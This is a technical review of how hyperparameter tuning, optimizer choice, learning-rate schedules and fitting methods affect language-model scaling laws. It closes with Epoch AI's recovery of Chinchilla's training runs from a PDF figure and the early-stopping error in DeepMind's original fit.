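### Counting the runs

With one training length per model size, a modest grid of 10 model sizes, 5 learning rates, 4 batch sizes and 3 values of an optimizer setting such as β₂ requires 600 runs, compared with 10 without tuning. With five training lengths per size, it requires 3,000.

Tuning one setting at a time would need only 10 runs per size instead of 60. But the best learning rate depends on the batch size, so someone who tests new batch sizes at the old learning rate will usually find that the old batch size looks best.

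Large models use most of the compute in a sweep, so the number of runs is a poor guide to the total. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP. If each size is about 1.4 times the last, as in Porian and colleagues' grid, the compute per run doubles at every step. The 60 runs at the largest size then use half of the compute, and the whole sweep uses about 120 times as much as a single run of the largest model. The five smallest sizes account for 300 of the 600 runs but only 3% of the compute, which is the argument for tuning small models and extrapolating.

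### A sweep over small models

Porian and colleagues swept learning rate, batch size and β₂ on models from 5 million to 221 million parameters. At each model size and batch size, they took the lowest loss across the β₂ values, fitted a smooth curve of loss against learning rate and found its minimum. They then did the same across batch sizes. They fitted a rule for how the best learning rate and batch size change with model size N, using models up to 108 million parameters and keeping the largest as a check. In the fitted rule, the learning rate falls as N^(−0.36) and the batch size grows as about N^0.70.

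Porian and colleagues' sweep nearly failed because they began with Adam's β₂ fixed at 0.95, a common choice for language models. β₂ sets how many past steps Adam averages over, which is roughly 20 at 0.95, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Small batches did badly at 0.95 but improved when 0.99 and 0.999 were added to the sweep. With 0.95 alone, the best batch size stops shrinking at some point as models get smaller, which breaks the clean power law. A researcher who never varied β₂ would have fitted a different rule and had no obvious reason to doubt it.

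The sweep used 2.04 × 10^20 FLOP, somewhat more than one of the scaling experiments it served (1.54 × 10^20). The team later calculated that sweeping only models of up to 57 million parameters, with a simple rule for choosing β₂ from the batch size, would have led to similar settings for 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP, a fourteenth of the compute. This is encouraging for anyone with limited compute, but the team knew the small models were enough only because they had also tuned the larger ones.

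To check the rule at full size, they trained their 901-million-parameter model on about 14 billion tokens with the predicted settings and with 12 alternatives. The predicted settings gave the lowest loss, 2.943. Halving the learning rate raised the loss to 2.947, and doubling it raised the loss to 2.964. Each run took nearly 8 × 10^19 FLOP, so the 12 alternatives together used more than four times as much compute as the original sweep.

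### Widening the grid until the optimum is inside

If the best result in a sweep lies at the edge of the grid, the real optimum may be outside it. The measured loss is then too high by an unknown amount. Because the optimum moves with scale, this can happen at some model sizes and not at others, and the resulting scale-dependent error bends the fitted scaling law.

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) studied both ordinary training and DiLoCo, in which several copies of a model train separately and synchronize only occasionally. For seven model sizes from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, they varied the learning rate by factors of √2 and the batch size by factors of 2, and extended each grid until the lowest loss was no longer at its edge.

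DiLoCo adds another setting, the "outer" learning rate used at each synchronization. The team tried five values of it with 1, 2, 4 and 8 copies of the model. Each combination of learning rate and batch size could need up to 21 runs, including one of ordinary training. The best outer learning rate hardly changed with model size above about 335 million parameters, so it could be tuned on a smaller model and reused without any formula.

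An interior optimum shows that the grid was wide enough, but it doesn't locate the optimum precisely. The loss is so flat near the best settings that noise can decide which grid point has the lowest loss. Charles and colleagues fitted a parabola to the losses and used its minimum for batch size, but they used the best grid point for the learning rate. Their fitted learning-rate exponent was −0.82 for ordinary training and between −0.78 and −1.10 for DiLoCo, depending on the number of model copies. Some of that spread may be real, but fitting each exponent to seven noisy grid points could also produce much of it.

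### Step Law and the DeepSeek rules

The largest of these sweeps comes from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, mostly at the Chinese developer StepFun. (This is a different Li from the one who led the *(Mis)Fitting* survey.) They trained about 3,700 models on some 100 trillion tokens in total, using nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 GPUs. The typical grid had eight learning rates and eight batch sizes. Their rule, called Step Law, is:

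learning rate = 1.79 · N^(−0.713) · D^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58 · D^0.571

Here N excludes the embeddings. The best batch size depends only on the amount of data, while the best learning rate falls with model size and rises with data. (One passage in the paper describes the best learning rate as rising with model size, which contradicts the formula and is presumably a slip.)

DeepSeek published an earlier pair of rules, based on compute (C) alone, in its 2024 paper on DeepSeek LLM. As Li and colleagues quote them, the learning rate is 0.3188 · C^(−0.125) and the batch size is 0.2920 · C^0.3271. These rules assume that model size and data grow together in a fixed way, so they give the same settings to a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly if the compute is equal. This is awkward for scaling studies, which need to compare such models.

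To make the rules comparable, the table shows what each implies for a tenfold larger model at 20 tokens per parameter. The last column gives the excess loss over the best of 120 runs in StepFun's test of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Rule | Learning rate varies as | Batch size varies as | Learning rate, model 10 times larger | Batch size, model 10 times larger | Excess loss in StepFun's test |
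|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | C^(−0.125) | C^0.327 | divided by 1.8 | 4.5 times | 0.93% |
| Porian and colleagues | N^(−0.36) | N^0.703 | divided by 2.3 | 5.0 times | 0.37% |
| Step Law | N^(−0.713) · D^0.307 | D^0.571 | divided by 2.5 | 3.7 times | 0.09% |
| Charles and colleagues, ordinary training | N^(−0.819) | N^0.281 | divided by 6.6 | 1.9 times | not tested |

The first three rules are more similar than their formulas look. Porian and colleagues compared their rule with DeepSeek's and found that the batch sizes agreed within 60% across their models, while the learning rates differed by a factor of two to three. They suspect that some of this comes from the two teams' different weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training. The rule from Charles and colleagues differs most from the others. Its batch size grows more slowly, so by the square-root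 rule its learning rate should fall faster, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

At StepFun's test point, the DeepSeek rule gives about half of Step Law's learning rate (0.0008 against 0.0016) and 1.7 times its batch size. The resulting loss is less than 1% higher, or about 0.02 nats at a loss near 2. Under the original Chinchilla coefficients, a developer would need roughly a fifth more compute at this scale to make up that difference, which is significant but not disastrous.

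The test point lay outside the data used to fit Step Law, so this was a real prediction, but the comparison favoured Step Law in other ways. The test model had more than 90 tokens per parameter, while Porian and colleagues had tuned their models at 20 and with a constant learning rate. StepFun also used its own training method throughout, including a decay to a fixed final learning rate of 0.00001. It is more common to end at a tenth of the peak rate, but then a high peak leaves the final steps too large. When StepFun tried this on a 1-billion-parameter model, the best peak learning rate was lower. The best learning rate therefore depends on the schedule as well as on N and D, so rules measured under different schedules may disagree.

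StepFun also kept β₂ at 0.95 in every run. For its shortest runs, of a few billion tokens, Step Law gives batches of under 262,000 tokens, and Porian and colleagues found 0.95 too low for batches that small. Nobody seems to have checked whether a higher β₂ would change StepFun's exponents.

However, the best settings were similar across model shapes. For models with 429 million parameters and 8 billion training tokens, the best learning rates all fell between 0.00098 and 0.00195, and the best batch size was always 131,072 or 262,144 tokens. Step Law predicts a learning rate of 0.0014 and a batch size of 262,000 tokens. Its predicted settings also gave losses within 0.5% of the lowest for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and within 0.25% for three other mixtures of training text.

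The 120 runs at the test point alone used about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly 400 times as much as Porian and colleagues' entire sweep. Other researchers can't repeat work on this scale, which makes a rule useful to them but also makes it hard for them to check whether the rule suits their own training method.

### Transferring settings from small to large models

A different approach is to change the model so that the best learning rate stays the same as the model grows. The best-known method is the maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Greg Yang, Edward Hu and others introduced in 2022. It scales each layer's initial weights and learning rate according to the layer's width, so that one training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any width. A researcher can then tune the base learning rate on a narrow model and use it for a wide one.

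At 20 tokens per parameter, a trial with a 100-million-parameter model takes a ten-thousandth of the compute needed for one with a 10-billion-parameter model. But the full saving requires training the small model on proportionally less text, and μP doesn't cover that change. Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026) note in *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* that transfer across model sizes typically requires a fixed batch size, momentum and training length. If the small model has to train on the same 200 billion tokens as the large one, each trial takes a hundredth of the compute, which is still a useful saving.

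Li and colleagues add that μP requires changes to the initialization and attention. They also say that neither μP nor its extensions predict the best batch size or show how to adapt the learning rate to different training data. Later work has extended hyperparameter transfer to models of different depths, but most practitioners use fitted rules like those in the table when batch size or training length changes.

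Measuring scaling-law coefficients requires a grid of runs that varies both N and D, and μP helps only with N. If a researcher tunes every model at one training length and reuses the settings for much longer runs, those runs may perform slightly worse than they would if tuned at their own length. Extra data then looks less valuable than it is, and the fitted data exponent β is too small.

When Charles and colleagues trained models on 4 and 16 times the usual amount of text, they kept the settings they had tuned at 20 tokens per parameter. They relied on a normalization step inside the attention layers that makes models less sensitive to the learning rate. For 16 times the data, Step Law's formulas give a learning rate 2.3 times higher and a batch size 4.9 times larger.

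### What optimization theory predicts

Shulgin and colleagues tried to derive such rules instead of fitting them. They started from a mathematical upper bound on how far a run can remain from a solution, for a family of optimizers that includes a close approximation of Adam. They then looked for the settings that make this bound as small as possible. With model size and momentum fixed, and for long runs, it simplifies to:

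bound ≈ c₁·b/(η·T) + c₂/√b + c₃·η

Here T is the number of training tokens, b is the batch size, η is the learning rate, and the three c's are constants. The number of steps is T/b, so the first term shrinks when the optimizer takes more steps or longer ones. The second term comes from gradient noise. The third grows when steps are too long for the shape of the loss surface.

The best η balances the first and third terms, which makes it proportional to √(b/T). This reproduces the square-root rule for batch size. At a fixed batch size, it also halves the best learning rate when the data quadruples. Substituting this η leaves one term proportional to √(b/T) and another proportional to 1/√b. Their sum is smallest when b grows as √T, and the learning rate then falls as T^(−1/4).

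Momentum is the optimizer's running average of recent gradients. When Shulgin and colleagues let it vary as well, the best batch size grew only as T^(1/6) and the learning rate fell as T^(−7/12), but the bound still shrank as T^(−1/4). The bound shrinks at that rate whether the batch size stays fixed or grows at any rate up to √T, as long as the learning rate and momentum change to match. With batch size and learning rate already at their best, retuning momentum improves the bound by a factor of at most 1.19. But if batch size and momentum both stay fixed, the noise term never goes away.

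This would explain why careful groups publish different exponents. If good settings form a long, nearly flat valley, small differences in method or noise determine which point in it looks best. This picture also fits the trouble with β₂. Porian and colleagues, like DeepSeek, found that results got worse below an optimal batch size, although the usual critical-batch-size theory implies that smaller batches should do no harm. They suspected that further tuning of β₂ might remove the effect. In Shulgin and colleagues' analysis, such an optimum appears when momentum is fixed and mostly disappears when momentum is tuned. They also cite a 2025 proposal by Martin Marek and others for adjusting β₂ when the batch size changes. For Porian and colleagues' smallest model, this adjustment changes β₂ from 0.95 to 0.996, which is between the two values Porian and colleagues had added to their sweep.

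The theory agrees reasonably well with experiment on batch size. It predicts that batch size grows with data to the power 0.5, while Step Law found an exponent of 0.57 and two other studies listed by Shulgin and colleagues found 0.45 and 0.82. Shulgin and colleagues also list DeepSeek's exponent of 0.33 as a power of the token budget, but it is a power of compute. Compute grows as the square of the data when the number of tokens per parameter is fixed, so the equivalent exponent for data is about 0.65.

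The learning rate is a bigger problem. With Step Law's batch sizes, the theory predicts that the best learning rate falls by a factor of 1.6 for every tenfold increase in data at a fixed model size, but in Step Law itself it doubles. The study with the batch exponent of 0.82 also found a rising learning rate, using μP to separate the effect of model size. Shulgin and colleagues ran a small experiment with a 160-million-parameter model and a constant learning rate. At their smallest batch size, the best learning rate fell from 0.003 to 0.001 after 2.5 billion tokens, as the theory predicts. They suggest that a rising trend can appear when researchers increase the token budget mainly through larger batches, but they do not resolve the conflict.

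It is too early to side with the theory, because its bound concerns the size of the gradient rather than the loss, and its analysis leaves out weight decay, warmup and learning-rate decay, all of which StepFun used. The theory paper's experiment tested a constant learning rate, so it doesn't show what happens with a decaying one.

### When the validation data changes the rule

All of these rules define the best settings as those with the lowest loss on some text, but the choice of text can change which settings are best. Yandex's Alice AI Team (2026), in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, found this while developing a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The team fitted its rule to models of roughly 5 and 10 billion total parameters, trained on 100 to 600 billion tokens, and found that the prediction depended strongly on both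 the validation data and the formula used for the fit.

The team first used text held out from the training data, as most scaling studies do. To test the resulting rule, it ran a comparison at 2 trillion tokens, halving the batch size from 16 million to 8 million tokens and lowering the learning rate to match. This shouldn't have helped if the original batch size had been close to the best, but the average benchmark score rose from 63.98% to 64.44%, with significant gains on 10 benchmarks, a loss on 1 and no clear change on 48. With 59 tests, chance would produce about three significant results, so the gain is probably real, though small.

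The Alice AI Team then checked whether runs with a lower loss also had better benchmark scores. Rankings by loss and by benchmark score agreed only 42% of the time when loss was measured on held-out training text. Agreement was 87% for selected web pages, 93% for benchmark data and 94% for selected code. At a batch size of 33 million tokens, averaging the predictions from several of these sets raised the recommended learning rate from 0.00051 to 0.00082 ± 0.00021.

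The high agreement figures are partly circular, because the team chose its code data for its agreement with programming benchmarks. The team also had a different goal from someone measuring scaling-law coefficients. If the law describes loss on held-out text, the right settings are the ones that minimize that loss, regardless of benchmark scores. The result is more useful as a warning about borrowing hyperparameter rules, since a rule tuned for one kind of text may leave models slightly mistuned for another. If that mismatch grows with scale, it will affect the exponents.

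The Alice AI Team also found an instability that a sweep for the lowest loss can miss. In its baseline run, the outputs of the expert layers grew rapidly and the loss then jumped. The team at first blamed the learning rate. It reproduced the failure in a model of the same width with fewer layers, so that experiments needed less compute, and found that a small penalty on the expert layers' outputs prevented it. The final model then trained stably at the predicted learning rate. If the team had instead lowered the learning rate, which would have seemed the obvious fix, it would have trained the large model at a rate that its own rule counted as too low.

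## Comparisons of training methods and how they change the measured curve

Every coefficient discussed so far applies to a particular training recipe, which includes an architecture, an optimizer, a learning-rate schedule, a dataset and a way of choosing the settings. A better recipe might save the same fraction of compute at every scale, or it might change the slope of the curve, so that the saving grows or shrinks as models get larger. These two cases are hard to tell apart using small runs, and researchers disagree about which describes the newest optimizers.

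### Constant savings and changing slopes

With compute split optimally, the reducible loss is K·C^(−γ), where K is a constant. Suppose an old recipe has K₁ and γ₁, a new one has K₂ and γ₂, and both have the same irreducible loss. The speedup f is the old recipe's compute, C, divided by the compute that the new recipe needs to reach the same loss. Setting the two losses equal gives:

f(C) = (K₁/K₂)^(1/γ₂) · C^(1 − γ₁/γ₂)

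If two training recipes have the same scaling exponent, the speedup from switching between them is the same at every compute budget C. A developer who changes recipe can then correct an old forecast with a single factor measured on small models. If the exponents differ, the developer needs a new grid of training runs.

If the new recipe's exponent is only 5% lower, say 0.147 instead of 0.155, its speedup over the old recipe falls by about 11% with every tenfold increase in compute. A new recipe that is 1.4 times as fast in small runs would lose its advantage after roughly a 600-fold increase and be slower beyond that.

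### Whether newer optimizers stay faster

AdamW adjusts each parameter using only that parameter's own gradient history. Newer optimizers such as Muon, Soap and Shampoo treat each weight matrix as a unit and multiply its gradient by other matrices. Papers proposing alternatives to AdamW have often claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested ten alternatives to AdamW against a carefully tuned version of it and found that many of the claims made for the alternatives rested on a weak baseline. Several earlier papers had trained AdamW with the learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe, and tuning that one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Giving both optimizers the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair either, because even similar methods can need different ones.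 The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, which is a similar method.

To avoid this, the team tuned one hyperparameter at a time and repeated the cycle until no change improved the loss by more than 0.003 nats. They did this for every optimizer in six combinations of model size and training length. In six more combinations, they tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale. To express the results as speedups, they fitted AdamW's loss against training tokens at each model size and calculated how many tokens AdamW would have needed to match each other optimizer.

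No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Matrix-based optimizers were the fastest, but their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At 1.2 billion parameters, they no longer had an advantage on benchmarks, where AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon, a matrix-based optimizer, averaged 66.98%. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

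Three months later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They copied the widths and depths of Wen and colleagues' models but found that Muon, Soap and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size. They blame the shrinking gains in earlier work on poor rules for adjusting hyperparameters as models grow.

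| | Wen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 0.13 to 1.2 billion parameters | 0.19 to 1.4 billion parameters |
| Training tokens per parameter | 20 to 160 | 20 |
| Batch size | tuned, at least 0.4 million tokens | about 0.13 million tokens throughout |
| Extensive tuning | up to 0.52 billion parameters | 0.19 billion parameters only |
| Settings for the largest models | power laws fitted to the tuned runs | μP learning rates, weight decay proportional to 1/width |
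| Speedup at the largest size | about 1.1 | about 1.4 |

Qiu and colleagues' best evidence comes from deliberately using a worse scaling rule. When they scaled both Muon's learning rate and its weight decay as 1/width, which works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1x. When they scaled neither, the gains disappeared even faster. So scaling Muon badly would produce results much like Wen and colleagues'.

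Some evidence suggests this happened. For Muon, Wen and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate with scale. They kept a setting fixed if a single value came within 0.0064 nats of the best result in every smaller experiment, and Muon's weight decay met this test. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% change in loss can be worth 40% of the compute. At a loss near 3, 0.0064 nats would then be worth about 4%, which is large relative to the disputed gain of 10%. The 1.2-billion-parameter model is also three times as wide as the smallest, so under the 1/width rule its weight decay should be a third as large. A full sweep at that size would have exposed the problem, but the team ran one only for AdamW, where the extrapolated settings came within 0.003 nats of the best.

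However, the speedup had already fallen from 1.4 to about 1.3 among the models that Wen and colleagues tuned directly, so extrapolated settings can't explain that part of the decline. Qiu and colleagues also have less direct evidence about their larger models. Halving or doubling the learning rate and weight decay never helped those models, but Qiu and colleagues used the same small batch at every model size.

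The other differences in design make the disagreement harder to explain, because they should have given Wen and colleagues the larger speedup. Wen and colleagues used large batches, and both teams expect matrix-based optimizers to do relatively better with those. They also trained for longer, and they found that the gain grows with training length.

An obvious first test is to repeat Wen and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter Muon runs with a lower weight decay. At 20 tokens per parameter, each run takes about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. A convincing answer needs independent sweeps of learning rate, weight decay and batch size for both optimizers, at a size where the two predictions differ clearly. At 7 billion parameters, a sweep of 50 runs for one optimizer would take about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or half of Chinchilla's training compute. Until someone does this, a speedup measured at 1 billion parameters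 is weak evidence about a model 100 times larger. (The developers of Kimi K2 did use a variant of Muon, so at least one large developer was persuaded.)

The optimizer also changes how compute should be divided between model size and data. Qiu and colleagues found that the best ratio on their dataset was 9.6 tokens per parameter for Adam and 7.4 for Muon. A developer who switched to Muon but kept Adam's ratio would train a model about 12% smaller than optimal for the available compute.

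### What learning-rate schedules cost

Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate decays, so an optimizer that is ahead halfway through a run may finish behind. This rules out comparing recipes by their losses partway through long runs, although that method would take the least compute.

Measuring the loss at several training lengths takes a lot of compute with cosine decay. This schedule lowers the learning rate gradually over nearly the whole run, so each length needs its own run. Researchers can't simply extend a finished run, because by then the learning rate is too low for quick progress, and raising it again causes a spike in the loss.

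Porian and colleagues' experiments with a constant learning rate used 1.54 × 10^20 FLOP each, because one run per model size gave the loss at every compute budget it passed. Their experiments with cosine decay used 2.99 × 10^20 FLOP each. The ratio is about two because each budget in their grid is double the one before. Separate cosine runs for every budget use 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … times the largest budget, which is nearly twice the compute of the largest run alone. Over two datasets, the constant rate saved more compute than their whole hyperparameter sweep used.

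The saving from a constant learning rate comes with a higher loss. Decay hardly changes the allocation exponent, but in Porian and colleagues' experiments it seemed to make the loss curve steeper. A grid of constant-rate runs can therefore give a good estimate of the best model size but a poor forecast of its loss. A final model trained with decay should reach a lower loss than forecast, but how much lower can't be estimated from the small runs.

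Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, recommend a compromise that earlier researchers had also used, in which the learning rate stays constant for most of the run and then falls to zero in a short "cooldown". Because a cooldown can start from any saved copy of the model, one long run can produce finished models for several training lengths.

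Hägele and colleagues found that a constant learning rate with a cooldown over the last 10–20% of training matched cosine decay on small models. On a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the average benchmark scores were 46.26 for cosine and 46.20 for a linear cooldown. They also saw matching losses at 8 billion parameters, but only in a short run of 12 billion tokens. The learning rate has to be tuned separately for the cooldown schedule, since the best constant rate was about half the best peak rate for cosine. Averaging the weights from recent training steps avoids the cooldown and adds almost no overhead, but the loss was slightly worse.

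The method saved about half the compute in their scaling study, which had three training lengths per model. They also estimated that it would have cut the compute for the Chinchilla runs from 5.59 × 10^23 to 2.36 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming that DeepMind trained every model at 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter. Training those four runs from scratch takes 70 tokens per parameter in total. One run at a constant learning rate up to 22.5 tokens per parameter, plus four cooldowns, each 10% of its training length, takes 29.5.

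That estimate probably overstates the saving. DeepMind's longest run for each model was 16 times as long as its shortest. If the four lengths were spaced by equal factors, the longest run would use most of the compute under either method, and the saving would be about a third. Cooldowns save the most compute when a study needs many closely spaced training lengths.

### Gains that grow with compute

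In 2024, Anson Ho and others estimated that language-model training had become about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated which inventions were responsible. When the researchers removed improvements from a small model, they could account for a factor of less than 10. They argue that the missing gains appear only at large scale.

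To test this, they trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and similarly sized LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Reducible loss fell as C^(−0.093) for modern transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs. By the formula for f above, the transformer's advantage grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. Within the measured range, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

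Most later improvements to the transformer seemed to save a constant fraction of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of them together, including the type of normalization and how the model represents word order, the exponent changed only from 0.093 to 0.089. Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent also left the exponent almost unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues treat such differences as negligible, which is reasonable compared with the gap between transformers and LSTMs. But 0.089 is 4% below 0.093, and a difference of about that size would be enough to explain the shrinking advantage Wen and colleagues measured for Muon.

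The fitted curves, extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a typical budget for a notable model in 2023), give a total gain of 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352. The change from OpenAI's scaling law for balancing parameters and data to DeepMind's contributes another factor of 3.7, assuming developers followed those laws. Together the two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

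These totals are very uncertain. The largest transformer run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the totals require extrapolating by a factor of around 65,000. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Their statistical intervals for the exponents are only ±0.001 or less, but they expect the main errors to come from tuning, the dataset and the assumed irreducible loss of 1.9.

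Tuning is the most worrying of these. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that thorough sweeps at every size might improve the LSTM's slope. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, but in trials that used only 5% of the compute-optimal number of tokens, and the best rate can change with training length. If this hurt the LSTMs' performance more than the transformers', some of the measured difference in slope comes from tuning.

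The transformer exponent also depends on the training recipe. The value of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues obtained with the same tokenizer and slightly different text. Hoffmann and colleagues, who used a different tokenizer and dataset, found an exponent of about 0.155. Ten times the compute removes 19% of the reducible loss with an exponent of 0.093, and 30% with 0.155. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, partly because losses on different texts aren't directly comparable, so their total leaves out whatever developers gained from better data.

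Differences in slope also make the measured rate of algorithmic progress depend on the baseline. In a series of ever larger transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year because each model uses more compute than the last, while efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at about 2 times.

### Choosing an architecture from small runs

If the best methods only show their advantage at scale, small experiments might lead researchers to reject them. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small runs could settle the old question of where to place a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the network's internal values in a stable range. The original design placed them after each block's output is added back to its input ("post-norm"). Later designs moved them to the start of the block ("pre-norm").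 Lourie and colleagues say the field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm.

They first examined how much tuning a small scaling study needs. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models of up to 268 million. With 4 or 16 random hyperparameter configurations per size, they could see no reliable law. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

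Good settings are rare in small models. Only 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At 4 million, the smallest size, the chance that every random try misses that range is 72% with four tries, 27% with 16, and about 0.5% with 64.

Larger models are also easier to tune because fewer hyperparameters matter near the optimum. If k hyperparameters matter, the best of M random runs has an expected excess loss that shrinks as M^(−2/k). Quadrupling the number of runs divides the excess by 16 when k is 1, but only by 2 when k is 4. Lourie and colleagues estimate that k falls to about 1 as models grow.

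The comparison used models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. It included 128 pre-norm configurations at each size, and about 512 post-norm configurations at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. The experiment took about as much compute as training five models with a billion parameters each. Pre-norm was easier to tune and scaled better over the sizes tested.

Beyond those sizes, the answer depended on whether Lourie and colleagues assumed that both designs had the same irreducible loss, E. Pre-norm stayed ahead when they did, but post-norm eventually overtook it when each design had its own E. At very large scale both penalty terms become small, so the ranking depends mainly on the two values of E. Small runs hardly constrain E, because their losses are still far above it. In a separate test, Lourie and colleagues fitted the same kind of law to several independent samples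 of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The fits agreed near the data, but their estimates of E varied widely.

Using the same E for both architectures is reasonable if E represents the unpredictability of the text, which doesn't depend on the architecture. But the researchers already knew which design had won, and someone who didn't could have fitted separate values and reached the opposite conclusion about large models. Post-norm's fit also showed signs of incomplete tuning, despite the extra configurations, so its curve may understate how well the architecture can perform. Lourie and colleagues reply that a design is worse in practice if nobody can find good settings for it, and they base their conclusion on the whole pattern of evidence instead of the extrapolated curves.

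A stronger test would apply the method to a choice that large runs haven't yet settled, such as AdamW versus Muon. The method wouldn't work for choosing between datasets, because Lourie and colleagues assume that models with equal loss have equal abilities, which is true only when the training data stays the same.

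## Re-analysis of published data and the fitting error in the Chinchilla paper

Researchers can check a published scaling law without training any models if they have the losses it was fitted to. DeepMind didn't publish a table of these losses with the Chinchilla paper, but in April 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered many of them from one of its figures and repeated the parametric fit. Their coefficients differed clearly from the published ones, and one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors then confirmed that the original search for the coefficients had stopped too early.

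### Recovering training runs from a figure

The figure shows each run as a dot, with training compute on the horizontal axis, model size on the vertical axis and final loss as the colour. DeepMind published it as vector graphics, so the PDF contains the coordinates and colour of every dot. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the PDF to SVG, a text format for vector graphics, and wrote code to extract the dots. They used the axis labels to convert positions into FLOP and parameters. The figure doesn't show the number of tokens D, but it can be calculated from compute C and model size N as D = C/(6N).

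The loss was harder to recover because the colour bar covers losses from 2 to 5 on a logarithmic scale with only 256 colours. This limits the precision to about 0.01 nats, or 0.015 at the top of the range, which is coarse compared with Chinchilla's total reducible loss of around 0.2 nats. However, these errors should mostly cancel out over a few hundred runs.

The vertical axis has no tick marks, so the team assumed that the centre of each label marked its value. Derek Jones (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf*, extracted the dots again and got the same compute values but model sizes that differed by about 10%. He had calibrated the axis against a dashed line he took to be at 40 billion parameters. Besiroglu replied that the line was at about 39.5 billion, and Jones then calculated 39.554 billion from the neighbouring plot. The coordinates in Epoch AI's code imply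 the same value, so its model sizes were probably right, although Jones's post still presents his own as the correction. A 1% error in one reference point near the top of the logarithmic axis became an error of nearly 10% at the bottom. His refit changed α only from 0.35 to 0.33 and left β at 0.37.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, avoided the colour problem by using a different figure, in which height shows the loss and colour shows the compute budget. They decoded 115 runs. Their method typically recovers values to three or four significant figures, limited by the axis labels rather than the stored coordinates. To check the recovered points, their software redraws them and compares the result with the original file. Their refit gave an allocation exponent a of about 0.50.

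Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 runs and dropped five, which had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter and losses up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute budgets. Including those five raises β from 0.37 to 0.45 and makes the standard error of B about five times B. DeepMind's formula fits the data badly whether or not the five runs are included.

### The two formulas

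DeepMind's fit, as printed, and Epoch AI's refit are:

DeepMind: L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Epoch AI: L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The size terms are nearly the same in both fits. In the data term, B is five times larger in the refit, but the larger exponent β offsets this. At 10 billion tokens, the floor E and the data penalty add up to 2.275 nats under both DeepMind's unrounded coefficients and the refit. At 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount used for Chinchilla, they add up to 1.84 nats under DeepMind's coefficients and 1.89 under the refit. The refit has a higher floor and a data penalty that shrinks faster, so the formulas differ most on large training runs, the ones developers want to predict.

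The refit came closer than DeepMind's formula to the measured loss for 90% of the runs. DeepMind's formula was off by 0.05 on average, more than three times the largest error that Besiroglu and colleagues expected from reading the colours. Even after they shifted E to remove this average error, DeepMind's formula fitted much worse than theirs.

None of this explained what had gone wrong. In the first version of their paper, they considered whether DeepMind had plotted its data incorrectly or used losses from partway through training.

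### A search that stopped too early

The error arose because DeepMind's program averaged the Huber penalties over all the runs for each candidate formula instead of adding them up. Averaging doesn't change which formula is best, because it divides every total by the same number. But the search algorithm stops when its progress falls below fixed thresholds, and averaging across 400 runs made its measured progress 400 times smaller, so it stopped too early.

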